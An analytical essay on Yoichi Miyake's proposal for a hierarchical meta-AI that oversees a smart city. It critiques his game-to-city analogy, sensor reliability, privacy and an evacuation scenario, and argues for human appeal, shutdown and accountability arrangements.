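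Miyake had a limited part in this work, according to the published accounts. The three companies do not mention him in their announcement of the wheelchair trial, and Yamagishi does not mention him when describing the Kokubunji experiment. However, his laboratory belongs to the same research centre as Toyoda's, he wrote the SSCP paper with Toyoda and Kasuya, and he has discussed central and distributed AI with Hitachi staff.

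### Other systems for buildings and robots

Companies have developed some of the same functions without using Miyake's model. From December 2019 to February 2022, Kasuya led a Takenaka project to control building equipment with AI. The system, which Takenaka tested at its own research institute, adjusted lighting and air conditioning using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions.

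Where the AI controlled the lights, they used 29.3% less energy over a year than under ordinary local control. Those areas accounted for about 60% of the building's lighting, so the overall lighting saving was 17.6%. For air conditioning, Takenaka reports a saving of 10.6% in its detailed results but 20.6% in its summary. The lower figure is more consistent with the seasonal savings of 14.4% for cooling and 8.3% for heating.

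The project did not involve robots, so it is more informative about sensing than about Miyake's three AIs. In fiscal 2021, Takenaka evaluated a system that combined six cameras to detect people. It found only 52% of the people present, and 59% of its detections were correct. Takenaka attributed the missed people mainly to differences in brightness and to furniture blocking the view, and expected further training in the actual rooms to help. Such an error may waste some electricity when the system controls lights, but it could cause a collision for a wheelchair with no obstacle sensors.

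Robots can also fill gaps in a building's sensing. Takahashi and colleagues describe robots at Ritsumeikan University's Osaka Ibaraki campus that patrol with sensors and send their readings to the building's data platform. The campus also has fixed sensors, but many older buildings lack them, and installing them is expensive. Some of the knowledge in the environment may therefore have to come from the robots that use it.

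Fujitsu's spatial world model, described in *Modeling interactions between people, objects, and robots in space*, combines both sources. It merges images from cameras in the room and on the robots into a 3D scene graph, which records the people, robots and objects present and how they relate to each other. The system uses this graph to predict what they will do next and to coordinate several robots, for example by preventing a collision that neither robot could foresee from its own position. This is close to what the spatial AI and meta-AI do in the lobby example. Fujitsu developed the technology itself and intends it for offices, shops and public buildings, where the same group of robots could guide visitors and provide security.

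## Oversight by a city AI and the case for it

For a city, Miyake proposes a hierarchy of AIs, whereas the delivery robot's building needed one meta-AI above a few machines. In a diagram in his May 2026 slides, the intelligence of the whole city is at the top. Under it are an AI for all traffic and AIs that monitor and control each area, and further down are AIs for individual buildings, roads, squares and flows of people. The lower AIs send reports up the hierarchy and receive "restraint and delegation" from above.

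The slide does not define "delegation" or "restraint". Presumably, delegation means that a higher AI gives a lower one a job and lets it choose the method, and restraint means that the higher AI forbids something. For example, the city's AI might ask the traffic AI to clear a stadium crowd, let it choose the timing of the lights, and forbid it from sending cars past a hospital.

Miyake's 2023 slides describe a similar chain of command for strategy games, in which a commander considers the whole map, sub-leaders consider areas and members consider zones. "Orders" pass down this chain. He uses milder words for the city, which suggests that he wants the AIs in the middle to make many of the decisions.

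### Central or distributed control

Miyake calls the MCS-AI model autonomous and distributed in the bulletin article, but writes in the 2021 paper that meta-AI "controls a whole city". These descriptions are compatible if many AIs work out the details and one makes the final decisions.

The 2023 slides show how a city could put detailed guidance in an agent's map, as notes attached to each patch of space. Examples include a recommended flying height of 5 metres, a warning to avoid hitting a glass wall, and an instruction to send "message 001" to use the lift. A drone with this map can cross a building without an order from the centre.

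Miyake has also discussed with researchers at Hitachi whether AI will become more centralised or more distributed. Their discussion covered the cloud (remote data centres) and the edge (computers close to users). Where AIs run is partly separate from whether one oversees the others, because a city could run each AI on a computer in its own building and still let one of them overrule the rest.

Kent and his co-authors come closer to addressing the question of authority. They describe meta-AI as an "observation and command centre", although each agent in their simulated cities operates independently of the others.

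Miyake's philosophical writing leans away from this kind of oversight. According to The Ghost in the Shell, he contrasts "Western AI", which works top-down from words and logic, with "Eastern AI", which works bottom-up from bodies and relationships. Caring for the city as a body fits the Eastern kind, but a consciousness that restrains everything beneath it looks more Western.

The AIs in Miyake's city share the work under a central authority. A lower AI can report a problem, but the diagram shows no way for it to refuse an instruction. The description "distributed" would be more accurate if Miyake added one.

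### The argument from games to cities

Miyake's case for the city's AI rests on an analogy. He does not set it out in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. In a game, a meta-AI makes the game better by watching all of it and adjusting it.
2. A city resembles a game world in the ways that make this work.
3. Therefore, a meta-AI could protect a city and take care of it.

The claim about games has fair support. In his thesis, Miyake cites the model's use in Final Fantasy XV and the experiment with game developers as evidence, and directors like the one in Left 4 Dead can clearly control a game's pace. However, Miyake wants AI to change rather little in a game. In the 2026 slides, he suggests that people make 100% of the content and AI adds another 20% to suit each player, perhaps an extra floor in a dungeon or a slightly different enemy. This supports an AI that adjusts a traffic plan engineers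 have already written, but it gives much less support to one that runs a city.

The weaker premise is that cities resemble games. The 2023 slides include a rule from SimCity's simulation engine for a mustard factory, which uses one unit of money, six of mustard and one empty bottle to produce one bottle of mustard and five units of pollution. If the factory runs short of mustard, it buys more. A meta-AI for that city could calculate exactly what closing the factory would do. Nobody has such a rule for a real factory, whose owner might respond by moving production abroad or suing the city.

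A real city also has to find out what is happening through sensors that make mistakes. Suppose it has 2,000 underpasses, each with a flood gauge that gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The city's AI then receives two false alarms on an average day, or 730 a year. Miyake could reply that engineers know how to deal with unreliable sensors. With a second gauge in each underpass, and a rule that both must agree, the expected number of false alarms is

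2,000 × (1/1,000)² × 365 = 0.73 a year

This reply works on an ordinary day, but the calculation assumes that the two gauges fail independently. A storm can cut the power to both or bury both in mud, leaving the AI with the least reliable information when it needs it most.

Connecting the sensors and services is hard too. In 2015 the city of Columbus, Ohio, won a $40 million smart-city competition run by the US transport department. John Rossant writes in *Smart cities failed. Sentient cities are coming next* that by 2020 the city's traffic was still congested and its systems did not work together. Rossant runs a company that holds conferences on the future of cities, so he has an interest in announcing a new phase for cities. But if he is right about Columbus, a hierarchy that depends on reports from every building and road will be difficult to build.

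### Residents who disagree and cannot quit

Even with perfect sensors, a city's AI would have to choose between people. The 2023 slides show how strategy games handle a similar problem with a "conflict manager", which gives each unit a priority for each possible job and compares the priorities to decide which job the unit gets. The developers can set these priorities as they like because the units, unlike a city's residents, have no views about them.

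Residents of a city can want different things. If the city closes a shopping street to cars on Saturdays, a café owner may gain customers while a furniture shop loses them. Someone has to decide how much each business matters before an AI can compare priorities. A player who dislikes how a game is run can stop playing, but the furniture shop's owner has a lease, and perhaps children at a local school, so it is harder for them to leave.

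Several critics make related objections to smart cities in general, though they are not writing about Miyake. The urbanist Adam Greenfield, interviewed by Gregory (2013) in *Networked Devices and Public Space*, argues that a smart city would recognise that "its intelligence vests in citizens themselves". This is nearly the opposite of Miyake's definition, in which the city has an intelligence of its own. Takenori Inoki, a professor emeritus at Osaka University, warns in a January 2023 newspaper column that digitising city life leads to more planning from above, and cites Google's failed project in Toronto.

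In UnHerd's *The truth about 'Smart Cities'* (2025), the philosopher Matthew Crawford discusses a vision of the city that treats human unpredictability as a "bug". He and his interviewer also discuss people who destroyed cameras in London that enforce a charge on polluting vehicles. The destruction shows what can happen when people object to a system they cannot leave, a risk that a game's characters do not pose to its meta-AI.

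Miyake's best reply is to limit the AI to aims that almost everyone shares. This works fairly well for protecting residents from disasters, such as flooding in an underpass. It doesn't cover his other aim of making residents' lives better, because they disagree about what would do that.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Miyake's ideas about generated game content rely on failures doing little harm. In the 2026 slides, he accepts that much of what an AI generates will be dull, and suggests that players share their results because perhaps one in a thousand will be a masterpiece. A dull dungeon only bores a few players for an evening, but a city cannot carry out a thousand evacuations to find one that works well.

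A city AI could make its mistakes in simulation, but that helps only as far as the simulation is accurate, which is doubtful for crowds. A better safeguard would be to sort actions by how easily someone can reverse them. A city could let an AI experiment with giving a bus lane ten extra seconds of green light, because the AI can undo the change at the next cycle. A person should probably approve opening a floodgate onto farmland, which is much harder to reverse. Game developers have little reason to sort actions this way, since a player can restart the stage.

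### Sensing and privacy

To give its AI the complete view that a game's meta-AI has, a city would have to monitor its residents.

Stephanie Sherman notes in *The Polyopticon* (2022) that debates about smart cities often invoke the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. She objects that this comparison focuses almost entirely on the harms of urban AI and treats the technology itself as their cause. Her objection is fair, because some urban sensors, such as water gauges in drains, don't threaten privacy. The threat posed by Miyake's city therefore depends on what it measures.

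Kent and colleagues propose measuring demand for services instead of tracking individuals to personalise them. A sensor at the entrance can count how many people are in a building or room without identifying them, which gives the city data on the demand for lifts, heating or buses. They propose this for generating synthetic data, but it would suit a working city too. They also mention federated learning, in which separate computers train a shared model without pooling their raw data.

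Counting protects people's privacy best in large groups. A count of 400 people entering an office tower reveals little about any of them, but a sensor that counts the occupants of a one-person flat records when the resident comes home. Data that look harmless can also be revealing when combined. Koichi Hashida, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, gives the example of the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases of about 25 products, including unscented soap and mineral supplements. In *集中管理型AIから分散管理型AIへ* ("From centralised AI to decentralised AI"), he writes that such analysis can reveal things customers may not have noticed about themselves. Hashida is criticising companies that predict and steer consumers, not Miyake's city, but the same kind of inference would work on records of lifts and doors.

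The writer Cory Doctorow suggests reversing the flow of data. In *The case for … cities that aren’t dystopian surveillance states* (2020), he describes objects that broadcast how busy they are and whether they are in good repair. A resident's own device reads these broadcasts and makes recommendations privately, without sending anything back. The spatial AI in Miyake's scheme could work like this, because it already supplies information about a space to the agents in it, but the meta-AI could not, because it needs reports from below to coordinate anything.

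### A closed road in an evacuation

Suppose forecasters expect a flood to reach a low-lying district in 90 minutes, and 1,200 cars have to leave. The only road out has two lanes, each of which can carry 10 cars a minute. If one lane stays open to incoming traffic, only 900 cars can get out before the flood arrives. The city's AI therefore closes the road to incoming traffic and opens both lanes to outgoing traffic, so all the cars can leave in 60 minutes.

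Twelve people outside the district now want to drive in, because each has a parent there who can't leave without help. Each incoming car blocks one lane for two minutes, which takes 20 places from the evacuation, or one minute at full capacity. With all twelve trips, including the drive back out, the evacuation takes about 73 minutes.

If the forecast is right, there is time for everyone, and a complete ban would needlessly abandon twelve parents. If the water arrives after 65 minutes, the trips would leave about 150 cars waiting to get out. The AI can calculate both outcomes and estimate their likelihood, but it can't calculate how much danger the people in those cars should accept for the sake of the twelve parents.

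The AI may not even have the facts it needs. Under Kent and colleagues' proposal, it could learn that people remained in certain buildings but not that they used wheelchairs. A city could solve this with a voluntary register of people who need help. Those who joined would give up some privacy for a clear benefit.

Miyake's 2026 slides do not cover who may overrule the closure. A lower AI can send a report, but the city's AI can restrain it. Someone in a self-driving car might not be able to drive round the barrier as they could in an ordinary car, because spatial AI controls the flow of all vehicles in Kent and colleagues' design.

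People should make this decision, probably two of them. The official in charge of the evacuation has the forecast and can decide how many cars to let in. A police officer at the barrier can talk to the drivers and choose which ones go. The AI should then treat their decisions as fixed and plan around them. This is possible with 90 minutes' warning, but with only five minutes' warning before a tsunami, the city would have to apply rules its officials had agreed on beforehand.

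Miyake's model allows this arrangement. In his strategy-game diagram, the commander at the top is "player, or AI", so a person could hold that position in a city. Kent and colleagues also put people in charge of evacuations. They suggest using synthetic data to model scenarios so that city officials can plan the routes.

### Open problems and small frames

The evacuation is difficult partly because the problem changes after the AI has started solving it. Miyake himself argues in the 2026 slides that AI is bad at such problems. He defines a closed problem as one without chance events, such as medical image diagnosis, shogi or Go. He says AI already surpasses people at these but basically cannot handle open problems. He also says an AI never creates its own problems and cannot solve even a problem similar to the one people gave it. In slides from July 2026, he describes AI as specialist intelligence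 that can do only one thing, and gives the example of AlphaGo, which can only play Go.

It is strange to hold this view and also propose putting an AI in charge of a city, which is full of open problems. The view is also too pessimistic about current AI. AlphaGo could only play Go, but the leading models of 2026 write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, often from a loosely worded request.

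Miyake lists driving among the open problems, so it is a useful test of the claim that AI cannot handle such problems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has found in its own analyses that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence against the claim.

But driverless cars in San Francisco have driven into emergency scenes and blocked fire engines, and the city's fire department complained about this publicly in 2023. An AI can be much safer than people on average and still misjudge an emergency scene, which a city's AI would face in a disaster. A city would need to test its AI on such cases separately, because a good average could hide failures in them.

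Miyake's reply to the problem of giving an AI a city relies on what he calls a "frame", the setting of a problem. People can create and change frames, but most AIs cannot leave the one they have, so people can set the large frame and give each AI a small one inside it. In the evacuation, officials would decide that the district must empty and that some relatives may enter, and the AI would find the best use of the two lanes. Miyake gives route-finding as an example of a fully defined task that AI does better than people.

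This is a sensible division of labour, but it fits the AIs at the bottom of Miyake's hierarchy much better than the one at the top. An AI that coordinates traffic, buildings and crowds has to detect when a traffic problem has become a medical one. If people do that instead, they are doing much of the work that he assigns to the city's consciousness.

He also seems unsatisfied with small frames. On the next slide he writes that an AI connected to a person in this way is an extension of the person, and that this "is not cooperation", which requires the AI to remain a separate being. In his 2022 lecture, he went further and showed a society in which people enter positions that AI has prepared for them. The same lecture contrasts Buddhism, which frees people from worldly desires, with the wish of AI researchers to give desires to machines. An AI with desires might set its own problems, but there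 would be good reason not to put one in charge of a city's roads.

Miyake may be thinking of later technology. He writes in the 2026 slides that fully autonomous AI does not exist yet and will advance rapidly in the 2030s, and he identifies open problems that AI will eventually cover. If so, the contradiction about what AI can do disappears, but human control becomes more important, because a more capable AI could do more before anyone noticed a mistake.

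### Human control of the city AI

Oversight by an AI means that the AI monitors and steers the city. Miyake says much more about this than about human oversight of AI, in which people check and correct the machine.

Miyake uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop" in the 2026 slides, on a diagram of AIs that learn and generate content for a game. The phrase means that people take part in a system's cycle of decisions. For example, a designer might reject a dull dungeon before players see it. Miyake does not repeat the phrase in his diagrams of the city.

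He proposes that a city's AI should extend human intelligence. He argues that people become more intelligent by acting on an environment that responds, so a smart city with a meta-AI would enlarge what its residents can do. He also suggests that people come to trust an AI that is an autonomous being. A resident who learns from the city's AI that a road will flood in ten minutes is better informed, but she still has no power to correct the AI when it is wrong, and her trust might make her slower to notice its errors.

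Another slide divides AI into a kind that works alone and a kind that works in a pair with a person. Miyake appears to connect the first with social infrastructure and the second with personal services. If so, the AI used for social infrastructure would have the least human involvement, even though it affects the most people.

The paired kind could still help with appeals. Miyake expects each person to have a single agent that deals with other agents on their behalf. In the evacuation, a daughter's agent could tell the city's AI that her father needs oxygen and request an exception. The city would have to require its AI to pass refused requests to a human official, because otherwise only machines would handle the appeal.

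Miyake's 2026 slides and posters describe no appeal procedure, no way to shut down the city's AI and nobody responsible for its mistakes. His hierarchy would make a shutdown easier because the lower AIs already run the details. A city could switch off the top AI while the traffic lights and lifts kept working. Officials could practise this on a quiet night each month to find out which services had come to depend on the top AI.

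Accountability is harder because delegation spreads a decision over several AIs. If a drone hits someone, the city's AI may have set its goal, an area's AI its deadline and the drone's own AI its path. An investigator would need a record of what each AI received and sent. Miyake's 2026 slides include a "Mother AI" that creates agents, gives them knowledge, and later removes them and absorbs what they have learned. A city that used one would have to preserve each agent's records before the Mother AI removed the agent, and name an official or company legally responsible for what the agent did.
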